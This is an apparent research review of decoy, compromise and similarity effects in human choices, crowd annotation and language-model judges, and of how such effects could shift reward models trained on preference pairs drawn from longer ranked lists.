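Across their project, Frederick and colleagues found significant attraction effects in four of five tests where people saw only numbers, and in two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers. They found none in 27 tests with more natural options. These tests included the best-known popular example of the effect, in which a magazine offers a web subscription, a more expensive print-and-web subscription, and a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one. An earlier study of 59 business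 students had found that adding the print-only decoy raised the combined subscription's share from 43 to 72 percent, but when Frederick and colleagues tested 2,003 web users, the share fell from 25 to 21 percent.

Yang and Lynn (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*. They tried to produce the attraction effect 91 times, using 73 menus from 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable effects. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce four or five, so some of the 11 were probably real. But 11 was significantly fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect substantially smaller.

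Numbers may matter because people can calculate with them, which they can't do with photographs. Frederick and colleagues give the example of three cars that get 25 miles per gallon for $25,000, 35 for $35,000 and 36 for $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first car and the second, but $7,000 between the second and the third, so the $35,000 car looks like a bargain.

A decoy can also widen the range of values on the attribute where the target is weak, which makes the target's disadvantage look smaller. For example, adding a juice rated 30 makes the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller, but adding a diluted grape drink doesn't similarly shrink the difference between grape and cherry.

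### Conditions for the effect

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 with a list of circumstances that can weaken or remove the effect. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, summarise the list as follows:

- People already have a strong preference between the original options.
- They have difficulty seeing that the target dominates the decoy.
- They differ in how much weight they give to each attribute.
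- They strongly dislike the decoy, or strongly like it.

Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Simonson also defended the effect, saying that it still applies in today's market, with some caveats.

Some of the failed experiments clearly did not meet these conditions. People are likely to find a mouldy orange or an earwax-flavoured jelly bean disgusting, and 13 percent of participants chose the decoy hotel room, so not everyone thought it was worse than the target. The failure with gambles is harder to explain. Hardly anyone chose the decoy when the chances appeared as wheels, so people evidently recognised that it was inferior. Prior preferences can't explain the failure either. The effect appeared with percentages but not with wheels, even though people were more evenly split between the two original gambles with wheels. With the restaurants, people were also evenly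 split and rarely chose the decoy.

Rath and colleagues describe a further test from 2021, in which Trendl and colleagues used films as the options and met all of Huber's conditions. Trendl and colleagues found no decoy effect and concluded that the effect may be limited to stylised experimental materials.

An effect that depends on a long list of conditions can be hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on an unmet condition. Researchers can address this by measuring the condition separately. Before testing menus of three options, Rath and colleagues measured dominance by having people compare the options in pairs.

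### When is a decoy visibly worse?

An option can have worse attributes than the target without seeming worse to the person choosing. Rath and colleagues therefore define a good decoy by how people choose between pairs. People should nearly always choose the target over the decoy, but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy.

Counting wins shows why, to help the target, the decoy has to lose to the target but not to the competitor. Suppose someone compares the three options two at a time and gives a point for each win. The target and the competitor tie, so neither scores. The target beats the decoy and gets a point. If the competitor only ties with the decoy, the target wins overall. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target and the competitor have one point each, so the decoy has helped neither.

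Many perception experiments ask people to pick the largest of several rectangles. The target and the competitor have equal areas but different shapes, and the decoy is a slightly smaller version of the target. The decoy should have no effect on someone who judges area well, because they will see that it is smaller than both. The results have been inconsistent. In 2013 Trueblood and colleagues reported that changing which rectangle a narrower decoy resembled shifted choice shares by about 4 percentage points. Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with 179 people making 40 choices each. Spektor and colleagues later found that the effect reversed when the three shapes formed a triangle on the screen.

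Rath and colleagues compared rectangles with star-like shapes. For the stars, people judged which one would need the least extra sand to become a perfect square. When the shapes were shown in pairs, 61 students were better at telling the decoy from the target than from the competitor. The gap in accuracy was 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles, so the star decoys came closer to the definition of a good decoy. The attraction effect appeared when 42 students chose from three stars arranged in a triangle. In a later experiment, rectangles arranged in a triangle produced no effect on average, whereas Spektor and colleagues had found a reversal.

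The attraction effect can occur without numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence for it in two of three crowdsourced experiments that showed each option as a point on a scatterplot. The third was inconclusive. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) distinguishes visual attributes that people can perceive as magnitudes, such as a bottle's volume, from those they can't, such as colour. A point's position on a scatterplot is a magnitude, so people can easily see that one option is lower than another.

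The wheels do not fit this explanation well. People could read magnitudes from them (when Frederick and colleagues asked for estimates, the averages were 71 percent for a true 73 and 28 percent for a true 28), but the decoy still had no effect. Being able to see that the decoy is worse seems necessary for the effect but not sufficient.

### A map of decoy positions

Most experiments place the decoy at a few positions where the researchers expect an effect. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* describes an experiment that tested every position on a ten-by-ten grid of quality and price. Participants first estimated the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs. They then acted as an estate agent choosing the best-value house for a client. Each menu had a cheap, low-quality house, an expensive, high-quality one, and a third house from anywhere on the grid. Participants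 saw each house's photograph and rent, with a row of stars showing their own earlier estimate, and earned bonuses for accurate choices.

Participants ranked all three houses, so the researchers could measure preferences between the original two even when the third came top. They analysed 189 people, most of whom made more than a thousand choices each. The attraction and compromise effects both appeared clearly, but the similarity effect was absent on average. Adding a house that was better than one of the originals in both respects made people favour the other original, which mirrors the attraction effect.

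These effects were statistically clear but small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points. Participants preferred the expensive house about 70 percent of the time, so the effects equal a change of 0.15 to 0.25 in log-odds. The numerical decoys of Frederick and colleagues changed the log-odds by 0.8 or more. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that even when the effect appears in a task with photographs, it may be several times weaker than in the textbook examples.

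The map also shows that people differ. Those with a strong attraction effect tended to have a strong compromise effect (correlation 0.72), while the attraction and similarity effects were negatively correlated (−0.46). The average similarity effect can therefore be near zero even when near-copies compete for some people and help each other for others. A reward model fitted to pooled choices would learn only the average.

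### What should we expect with long responses?

The attraction effect should be weaker when annotators compare long responses. Annotators don't see the scores for brevity and detail that the earlier example used to draw its graph. One response may explain a step more clearly while another gives a better example, so annotators often can't say that either dominates. Annotators also differ in how much they care about style, length and caution. These conditions all match the list in Huber's reply, so both sides of the 2014 dispute have reason to expect a weak effect when the responses are unlike each other.

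Dominance is much easier to see when two responses share most of their text. Suppose an annotator sees a correct solution to a mathematics problem, the same solution with an arithmetic slip in the last line, and a correct solution by another method. The slip makes the second solution obviously worse than the first. But the annotator will probably also prefer the third solution to the second, in which case the flawed solution gives neither correct one an advantage. By the definition that Rath and colleagues use, a likelier decoy is a response that is obviously worse than a similar response but not clearly worse than a different kind of answer. A clumsily worded version of a warm, detailed reply might work this way, because annotators could still disagree about whether it is better than a terse reply.

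Asking annotators to rate each response for accuracy and clarity before choosing might also bring back the decoy effect, because the ratings form a small table of scores like those in the classic experiments. Frederick and colleagues tried similar tasks three times. Writing down the chances shown on the wheels did not bring the effect back, and neither did scoring the descriptions of orange juice. Rating the television photographs did, but only weakly. The decoy raised the target's share from 34 to 41 percent among people who rated the photographs before choosing. The rise among those who rated them afterwards, from 34 to 37 percent, was not significant. With 1,945 participants, that experiment could detect a small effect that the other two might have missed.

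### Documents, search results and translations

Three studies come closer to annotation because their participants judged texts. None of them asked people to choose between two chatbot responses and then added a third.

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers to rank three documents by their relevance to a topic. Document A was relevant and B was not. For some workers, the third document was C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well according to a standard search formula. For others it was D, an irrelevant document that resembled neither A nor B. Eickhoff built 50 such sets from each of three collections, one of web pages, one of medical papers and one of news reports. Workers ranked B first 35 percent of the time when the third document was C, and 12 percent when it was D.

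Both menus had three documents, so this is a test of IIA and not of regularity. Eickhoff does not state A's exact shares in the text, but A came first most often in both conditions, which sets limits on them. With C on the menu, A's share was at most 65 percent, so the odds of B over A were at least 35 to 65. With D on the menu, A received at least half of the remaining 88 percent, so the odds were at most 12 to 44. The odds of B over A were therefore at least about twice as high with C as with D, a difference of at least about 0.7 in log-odds.

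This is a large violation of IIA, but it may not be an attraction effect. Document A was also more relevant than C, so C was not a decoy that only the target beats. Eickhoff chose C to be a worse match than B, but did not require this of D. If some workers failed to recognise A as relevant and thought D looked better than B, D would have taken choices from B, while C, a weaker version of B, would have taken few. Workers with fixed but differing opinions could then produce the whole pattern. Eickhoff does not report the number of workers in this comparison or a significance test for it.

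Eickhoff then tested such judgements as training data, counting the workers' top-ranked document as relevant and the others as irrelevant. These labels agreed with expert judgements 71 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for labels from workers who judged one document at a time. Search algorithms trained on the ranking-based labels also did worse. On the news collection, one scored 0.26 instead of 0.32 on a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. But the two sets of labels came from different tasks. Making workers rank three documents and keeping only the top one could lower label quality even without a decoy effect.

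Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys that occurred naturally in search results. They used three sets of laboratory records, from 25, 50 and 28 people who researched set topics with Chinese search engines. A result counted as having a decoy if another result within five places of it had similar text but a relevance grade at least two steps lower. They compared these results with similar ones that had no decoy, and adjusted for the task, the user and position on the page.

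Results with a decoy had higher adjusted odds of a click in all three data sets, by 44, 24 and 141 percent. In the data set with 25 people, users clicked about 14 percent of results, and a 44 percent increase in the odds would raise that to about 19 percent. In an earlier pilot, *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, Chen, Sakai and colleagues (2023) misread the regression coefficient of 0.363 as a 36.3 percent increase in the likelihood of a click. Unadjusted click rates differed significantly in only one data set, where they were 31 percent with a decoy and 18 percent without.

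A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the regression did not adjust for relevance. To have a decoy, a result must be at least two grades more relevant than a neighbour, so results with the lowest grades can't have one. The results without decoys could be up to two grades above or below the results they were matched with. People may therefore have clicked on results with decoys more often because those results were more relevant. Clicks also differ from an annotator's choice because a user can click on several results, so clicking on one doesn't have to mean passing over another.

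Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had better control over what people saw in *Contrastive ESA*. Professional translators marked the errors in Japanese translations of 38 English documents and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The translations came from nine AI systems and a human translator, and each screen showed between one and four of them. Since each system's output appeared beside different translations on different screens, the researchers could check whether those other translations affected its score.

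A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average. Every estimate was a decrease, ranging from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on how many translations were on the screen and how the researchers measured the other translations' quality. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these estimates. By comparison, the best and worst systems were about 19 points apart when annotators saw three translations at a time, and two annotators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. Zouhar and colleagues consider the bias negligible for comparing systems, especially because random assignment shows every system alongside a similar mix of other translations.

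To violate IIA, a decoy or similarity effect must also change the difference between two translations' scores. If an excellent third translation lowers both scores by half a point, that difference stays the same. Zouhar and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared a translation's scores on screens where the other translations were more or less similar to it. Greater similarity lowered its score by 0.2 points on average, but the estimates ranged from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.1, with no consistent direction.

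The scoring task may have protected the annotators from context effects. The guidelines described what each range of scores meant, for example that a translation scoring 85 or more should need little or no proofreading, and annotators could go back and change earlier scores. An annotator who only picks the better of two responses has no such fixed reference. The choice also doesn't record how much better that response is. When two responses are nearly tied, a half-point shift that would hardly affect an average score can change which one the annotator chooses.

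## Do language models that choose or judge show the effects?

Language models now supply many of the choices used to train reward models. A developer gives a model, called a judge, a prompt with two or more responses and asks which is best. The judge's answers then become training data, as a person's would. If the judge's choice between two responses depends on which others it is shown, a context effect can enter the reward model without any human annotator.

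The effect would arise in the judge, which reads the responses together. A reward model typically scores each response separately, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) excludes reward models from the five of nine standard judge-bias tests that reorder the responses or refer to them by label. Such a reward model can learn the results of a judge's context effects, but it can't show these effects itself.

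Judges also differ from each other, so a context effect in one may not appear in another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that some judges favour longer responses while another does not, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such preferences.

### Position bias can look like a context effect

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list or its label. Adding an option changes the positions of the others, so researchers have to rule out position bias before they can call a change in choices a context effect.

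Position bias can be large. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict for 55.4 percent of pairs. A judge that ignored order would reverse its verdict at most half the time, and that often only if it chose at random, so a rate above 50 percent suggests that position affected the verdicts.

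In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested a model whose position bias looked like a reversed decoy effect. They scored the effect as the target's share of choices with a decoy minus its share without one. The original GPT-3 scored −0.15 when the target was the more expensive product and −0.17 when it was the cheaper one, but it was choosing the last option almost every time. Because they used every order equally often, a model that always chooses the last option picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17 without any decoy effect.

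Average probabilities can mislead even when every order is equally represented. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's, and the judge adds 2 to the score of whichever response comes first. A wins 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 27 percent when B does, which averages 61 percent. Now add a response so bad that the judge never chooses it. In a third of the orders this response comes first, so neither A nor B gets the bonus and A wins 73 percent of the time. A's average over all the orders rises to 65 percent. This looks like a violation of regularity, although the judge's underlying scores for A and B are the same as before.

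Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities solves the problem in this example, because the average is 1 for both menus. Researchers can also compare two menus of three responses, one with the suspected decoy or near-copy and one with an unrelated response, so that position bias affects both similarly.

### The first decoy experiments

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether training a model to follow instructions makes it more prone to human biases. They had models choose among products described by price and quality (frying pans, phones, cars or properties), then added decoys. A positive score in the table means the decoy raised the target's share.

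| Model before and after tuning | Target | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, DaVinci-003 | Expensive | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci, DaVinci-003 | Cheap | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | Expensive | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | Cheap | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral, Mistral-Instruct | Expensive | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Mistral, Mistral-Instruct | Cheap | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies biases such as the decoy effect. Their evidence on decoys is mixed, since only three of the six scores after tuning are positive. GPT-3's scores may have risen simply because the tuned version stopped choosing the last option. Flan-T5 chose the expensive target almost every time without a decoy, so its score could only fall. GPT-4 scored 0.38 for expensive targets and 0.05 for cheap ones, but they had no untuned version to compare it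 with.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a more consistent attraction effect. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter for six jobs. For a nursing post, the target candidate had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while the competitor had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so it was worse than the target on both counts but better than the competitor on patient care. Such decoys raised the target's probability of being chosen for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for all but mechanical engineering with GPT-4. For that job, GPT-4 did show the effect when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

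Valkanova and Yordanov tried decoys across the whole range of qualifications, and each decoy tended to help whichever candidate dominated it. Position bias can't easily explain this pattern. They averaged choice probabilities over all six orders of the candidates, which can leave some position bias behind, but that bias would favour the same candidate wherever they placed the decoy.

GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. A warning that explained the attraction effect, with an example and advice on avoiding it, made no significant difference on average. The test used only six jobs, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

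### Simulated people and the problem of memory

Both of these studies closely followed the classic experiments, which are probably in many models' training text. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reduced this overlap by using new products (printers, televisions and telephone plans described by price and quality). They tested 501 people and a simulated copy of each, made by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Each person and copy chose once between two products, once from a menu with a decoy, and once from a menu where an added option put the target in the middle. The order of these choices varied between participants.

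The people showed a significant attraction effect, but the copies did not, and the estimate for the copies was in the opposite direction. Neither group showed a compromise effect overall. Putting the target in the middle made no significant difference to how often people chose it, although those who took longer to answer did favour it. The copies chose the target significantly less often when it was in the middle.

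Peng and colleagues attribute the missing effects to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the copies tend to reason better than the people they imitate. Other explanations are possible. The copies chose the target far more often than the people did overall, which left fewer choices for a decoy to change. The analysis also measured the target's share of all choices, which can fall even when there is a compromise effect.

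Another experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that memorization can produce an effect. It used the original wording of a famous question about organ donation. Earlier, many more people had stayed registered as donors when that was the default. In this experiment, the default had a large effect on the copies but no significant effect on the 600 people. With a slightly altered question about green energy, the people showed a default effect and the copies did not. Peng and colleagues suspect the copies had learned the expected answer to the famous question from their training text. Such memorization may also have contributed to the decoy effects in earlier models.

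### A worse portfolio changes the odds

Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested IIA more directly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, then added a third that was worse than both and so was not a decoy for either one. Valkanova and Yordanov had found that candidates of this kind made little difference. Buchanan and Foster also swapped the portfolios' positions and averaged the log-odds to correct for position bias.

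The index used to measure IIA equals 1 if the log-odds between the original portfolios stay the same, and 0.5 if they change by about 1.1. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to satisfying IIA, at 0.92, and Gemma 4 had the lowest score, at 0.12. For a single comparison, these scores correspond to log-odds changes of 0.16 and 2.7. GPT-4o scored 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.50.

The index partly reflects how extreme a model's probabilities are. Gemma 4's log-odds respond to a given difference in expected return almost 40 times as strongly as Llama's, so the same proportional change in how each model values the portfolios lowers Gemma's index much more. For models whose probabilities Buchanan and Foster had to estimate from repeated choices, sampling error also lowers the index, because the index counts changes in either direction as violations.

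Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and violations of IIA have a common cause, and say that the two vary together strongly across models. Their figures show a weaker link, with a correlation of about 0.24 between the two indices across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored 0 for treating identical portfolios equally but 0.80 for IIA.

The models' rankings changed less than the strength of their preferences did. In this experiment, adding an irrelevant portfolio would therefore change the winner mainly when the other two were nearly tied. Preference strength still matters for a reward model because the model's score differences depend on it.

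### Almost 300,000 calls to one decision model

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that removing an unpopular answer from a survey question can also change a model's odds between the remaining ones. In its example, a model asked about the importance of family gives 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had very little probability, changes these figures to 75 and 15 percent, lowering the log-odds between the two answers by 0.9.

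A single example isn't enough to separate the effect of the menu from random variation between calls. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) designed a much larger experiment to separate the two in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, an online model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Most of the texts were customer queries, and the options were short labels for what the customer wanted.

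For each text, Rajput and colleagues offered the correct label and the strongest incorrect one, then added a third. They analysed the log-odds between the first two labels for 647 texts on which both had received at least 5 percent of the probability. To cancel position bias, they averaged the log-odds over matching label orders.

Identical calls to Jev often return slightly different probabilities, so the log-odds can appear to shift even when the added label has no effect. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice, squared the shift between the two menus, and subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeats. If the true shift is 0.3 and noise has a variance of 0.01 on each menu, the squared shift averages 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.11. The squared difference between repeats averages 0.02 for each menu, so half the sum is 0.02. Subtracting it leaves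 0.09, whose square root is 0.3.

Every kind of added label shifted the log-odds, with a typical shift (root mean square) of 0.20 to 0.52 in the two main data sets. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70 percent to about 63 or 76 percent. An unrelated label that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability still shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with random variation of 0.15 to 0.17. With 255 labels to choose from, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift reached about 1.

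These figures combine shifts in both directions, so they don't show which label became more likely. When the added label resembled the wrong answer and came last, the log-odds moved towards the correct answer by 0.10 on average. This is a similarity effect, since an attraction effect would have moved the odds towards the wrong answer. A label resembling the correct answer had no detectable average effect.

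The similarity effect may be smaller than 0.10, because random and unrelated labels also moved the odds towards the correct answer, by 0.03 and 0.05. The experiment also doesn't rule out an attraction effect in Jev, because the added label resembled the wrong answer but wasn't necessarily a worse version of it, which a decoy would be. Rajput and colleagues leave testing such decoys to future work.

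The near-duplicate test added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Jev's average probabilities fell between the values that Luce's rule and elimination by aspects predict for an exact copy.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
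| Jev's result | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wrong label, instead of half. The log-odds of the correct label over the original wrong label rose by 0.37, about half of the predicted 0.69. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original wrong label.

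Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This nearly eliminated the dependence on the menu, with shifts of no more than 0.02. But picking the label with the highest probability of "yes" gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the menu. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69 percent with separate questions and 85 percent with the menu.

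Scoring options separately may not reduce accuracy in every model. Kev-4B, a small model built to score this way, was slightly more accurate than Jev on difficult texts with two labels (75 percent versus 73 percent), but less accurate when there were 255 labels.

The main limit on applying these results to preference data is that the options were class labels, one of them correct. A judge comparing two good responses has far more text to read and often no correct answer to find.

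### Judges that read whole texts

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, had nine models rate the credibility of three full articles about COVID-19 treatments on a scale of 1 to 5. One article was accurate and another, the target, contained misinformation. The third was either a random article or a decoy, which covered the same subtopic as the target but was more obviously false.

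In one version of the experiment, models could also see their ratings from earlier searches on the same topic. GPT-4o then rated the target 0.3 to 0.5 points higher with the decoy on all three medical topics. The published averages for two Claude models repeat those of a Llama model, so the Claude results are unreliable. Among the other seven models, the target's rating rose significantly in 12 of 21 comparisons and fell in three. When the models judged each search separately, the rating rose in five comparisons and fell in six.

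Liu and He also analysed ratings from 540 people and found no significant change overall on any of the three topics. Many people may not have opened the decoy. In searches where they opened it before the target, the target's rating rose on one topic.

Liu and He conclude that language models are more prone to decoy effects than people. Their results don't establish a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because they tested whether the target's rating changed, but not whether it changed relative to the accurate article's rating. The random articles in the comparison condition were also often credible, so replacing one with a decoy changed the credibility of the alternatives as well as the target's similarity to one of them.

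An experiment in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is closer to how developers collect preference labels. Four language models chose the best of three complete answers to a prompt. Two of the answers came from closely related models, and Bakshi and colleagues balanced the answers' positions.

Adding a near-copy of an option took votes mainly from that option. Pooled over prompts, this shifted the log-odds by 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16). Elimination by aspects predicts a shift of 0.69 for a perfect copy.

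Part of the shift may come from pooling different prompts, just as pooling people with different tastes can create a similarity effect. If two related models both do well on coding prompts and poorly on poems, their answers compete for the same wins even if the judge follows Luce's rule on every prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tended to do well on the same prompts. The shift was smaller within individual prompts, and clear for only two of the four judges. This within-prompt result matters more for reward models, because they compare responses to the same prompt.

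The evidence for attraction effects in language models comes mostly from short descriptions of products and job candidates, the kind of option that also produces the strongest effects in people. None of these experiments gave a judge two complete responses and then added a clearly worse version of one of them.

Greater capability may not make judges less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a premium one. It kept the menu the same and varied the description of the purchase, for example as a treat or a routine replacement. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the description encouraged enjoyment over practicality. Using a larger model or having it reason before answering did not reliably reduce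 this sensitivity, and reasoning sometimes increased it.

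## How can a third response matter if the reward model learns only from pairs?

Most reward models learn from pairs, but attraction and compromise effects can still influence what they learn. Developers sometimes take the pairs from longer lists, where a third response can change how an annotator judges the other two. Annotators who see only two responses may also compare them with ones they saw earlier or only imagine. Even when nothing outside the pair affects any choice, comparisons with a third response can shift the fitted scores of the first two.

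### Pairs taken from longer lists

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that OpenAI's researchers showed annotators four to nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking of all of them. This was faster than collecting comparisons one at a time, because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The researchers trained the reward model on every pair with the Bradley–Terry loss.

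*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that comparisons from the same ranked list of responses are correlated, and that the reward model overfitted after a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one data set. The solution was to keep each list's pairs together in one training step and divide their loss by the number of pairs. Lambert explains that the division also stops prompts with long lists from dominating. It changes how much each list counts, but before this division the loss for preferring A to B is the same whatever else was on the list.

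If annotators follow Luce's rule, ignoring the rest of the list does no harm, because the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever other responses are shown. But if context effects change those odds, the training data mix comparisons made under different conditions, and nothing in a pair shows which conditions it came from.

Developers who use language models as judges still use lists. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 rate all four in a single request, so that it would compare them with each other and keep its standards consistent. They also trained a reward model on overall ratings that GPT-4 had given to each response separately. This model predicted human preferences less accurately than the one trained on joint ratings on one of four test sets (62 percent against 65) and about equally well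 on the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating the responses together may explain the difference, but the joint ratings also covered four separate qualities, and that may have helped too. Rating responses together could therefore make a judge more accurate while also exposing it to context effects.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open language models, describes a similar method. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

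This way of forming pairs carries context effects directly into the data. Suppose A and B are both on a list of four and there are no ties. When A comes first, the random draw pairs it with B a third of the time and records a win for A over B. When B comes first, the draw pairs it with A a third of the time and records a win for B. The recorded odds of A over B therefore equal the ratio of how often each comes first on the full list. Under Luce's rule, this ratio doesn't depend on the other responses listed, but a decoy for A raises it. The decoy improves A's record against B even though it isn't in the pairs that compare them.

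The judge's instructions may reduce the problem. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a judging prompt that follows the Tülu 3 guidelines. The prompt lists several texts together, with the instruction that they are "independent, and should be evaluated separately". This may not be enough, since an explicit warning about the attraction effect made no significant difference in Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment.

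*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) simplified the Tülu 3 recipe by removing the judge. It pairs a response from a small model with one from an even smaller model and assumes that the first is better, so there is no annotator's choice for a decoy to influence. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that combining such pairs with GPT-judged pairs worked better overall than either kind alone. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 data contain 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 from longer conversations. For the judged pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from a pool of 23 models, so menus of more than two responses may have influenced about half of the data.

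Judges can produce useful data by comparing just two responses at a time. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses with a pool of 30 models, then selected two per prompt for a judge to compare. Their method matched or outperformed earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the data.

It is harder to find out how developers collect preferences from human annotators. Lambert says that the most common method is a scale on which people mark which response they prefer and how strongly, and that developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several images at once and learn from the one they select. As of late 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. People outside the leading companies therefore can't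 say how much of those companies' data comes from lists.

### How lists can reverse a score difference

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 45 percent of the time when they see only those two responses, but 60 percent of the time when they see a list that also includes a decoy for A. A reward model trained only on the isolated pairs would score A below B by 0.20, since ln(0.45/0.55) is −0.20. A model trained only on A–B pairs from the lists would score A above B by 0.41.

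If the data contain both kinds of comparison, the model fits their weighted average. When a share q of the comparisons comes from lists, A wins 45 + 15q percent of the time, which reaches 50 percent when q is one third. The last column shows the factor by which the best policy multiplies A's starting odds over B when the penalty weight β is 0.1.

| Share of A–B comparisons from lists | A's win rate | A's score minus B's | Odds multiplier |
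|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| All | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |

If A and B start out equally likely, the policy trained on isolated pairs produces B more than seven times as often as A, while the policy trained on lists produces A 58 times as often as B. Training may stop before either policy reaches its optimum, which would make both differences smaller.

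A penalty weight of 0.1 is realistic. *Tulu 3* tried it with standard DPO, and used 0.0325 and 0.05 with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The final recipe used a version of DPO that adjusts for response length, so the penalty weight there isn't comparable.

The table shows shares of the weight in the training loss. Under InstructGPT's formula, a comparison from a list of four counts one sixth as much as an isolated pair, and one from a list of nine counts one thirty-sixth as much. A developer who mixed the two kinds of data this way would need many lists for the lists to supply a third of the weight.

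The assumed decoy effect, a shift of 0.61 in log-odds, is also fairly large. Decoys described by numbers have had larger effects, but in the experiment with photographs of houses the shift was only about 0.2. A shift that small would bring A and B to about 50–50 even if all the data came from lists. Smaller effects can therefore change which response scores higher only when the two are nearly tied. They could still affect the policy, because a shift of 0.2 multiplies the policy's odds of producing one response rather than the other by about 7 when β is 0.1.

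### Earlier comparisons and imagined options

Tversky and Simonson distinguished the options in the current choice from the background context, the options a person has seen before. In one experiment, people first chose between tyres with different prices and warranties. Those who had seen a much longer warranty for little extra money were less willing to pay for a longer warranty in their next choice.

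Annotators who judge many pairs in a row could show the same effect. After several comparisons in which a slightly longer response contained far more detail, an annotator may think the next long response offers too little for its length. The reward model receives only the prompt and the two responses, so it can't account for this history.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as information that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example. The other responses on a list and the pairs an annotator saw earlier also fit the definition. Earlier turns of a conversation don't if they are part of the prompt.

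Showing pairs in random order prevents any one background from consistently favouring one response, but it doesn't remove a background that all annotators share. Lambert explains that developers want annotators to compare responses from a recent version of the model in training, and that a vendor may deliver the comparisons in weekly batches. If the model becomes wordier between batches, annotators may judge the same pair differently in the sixth week than in the first.

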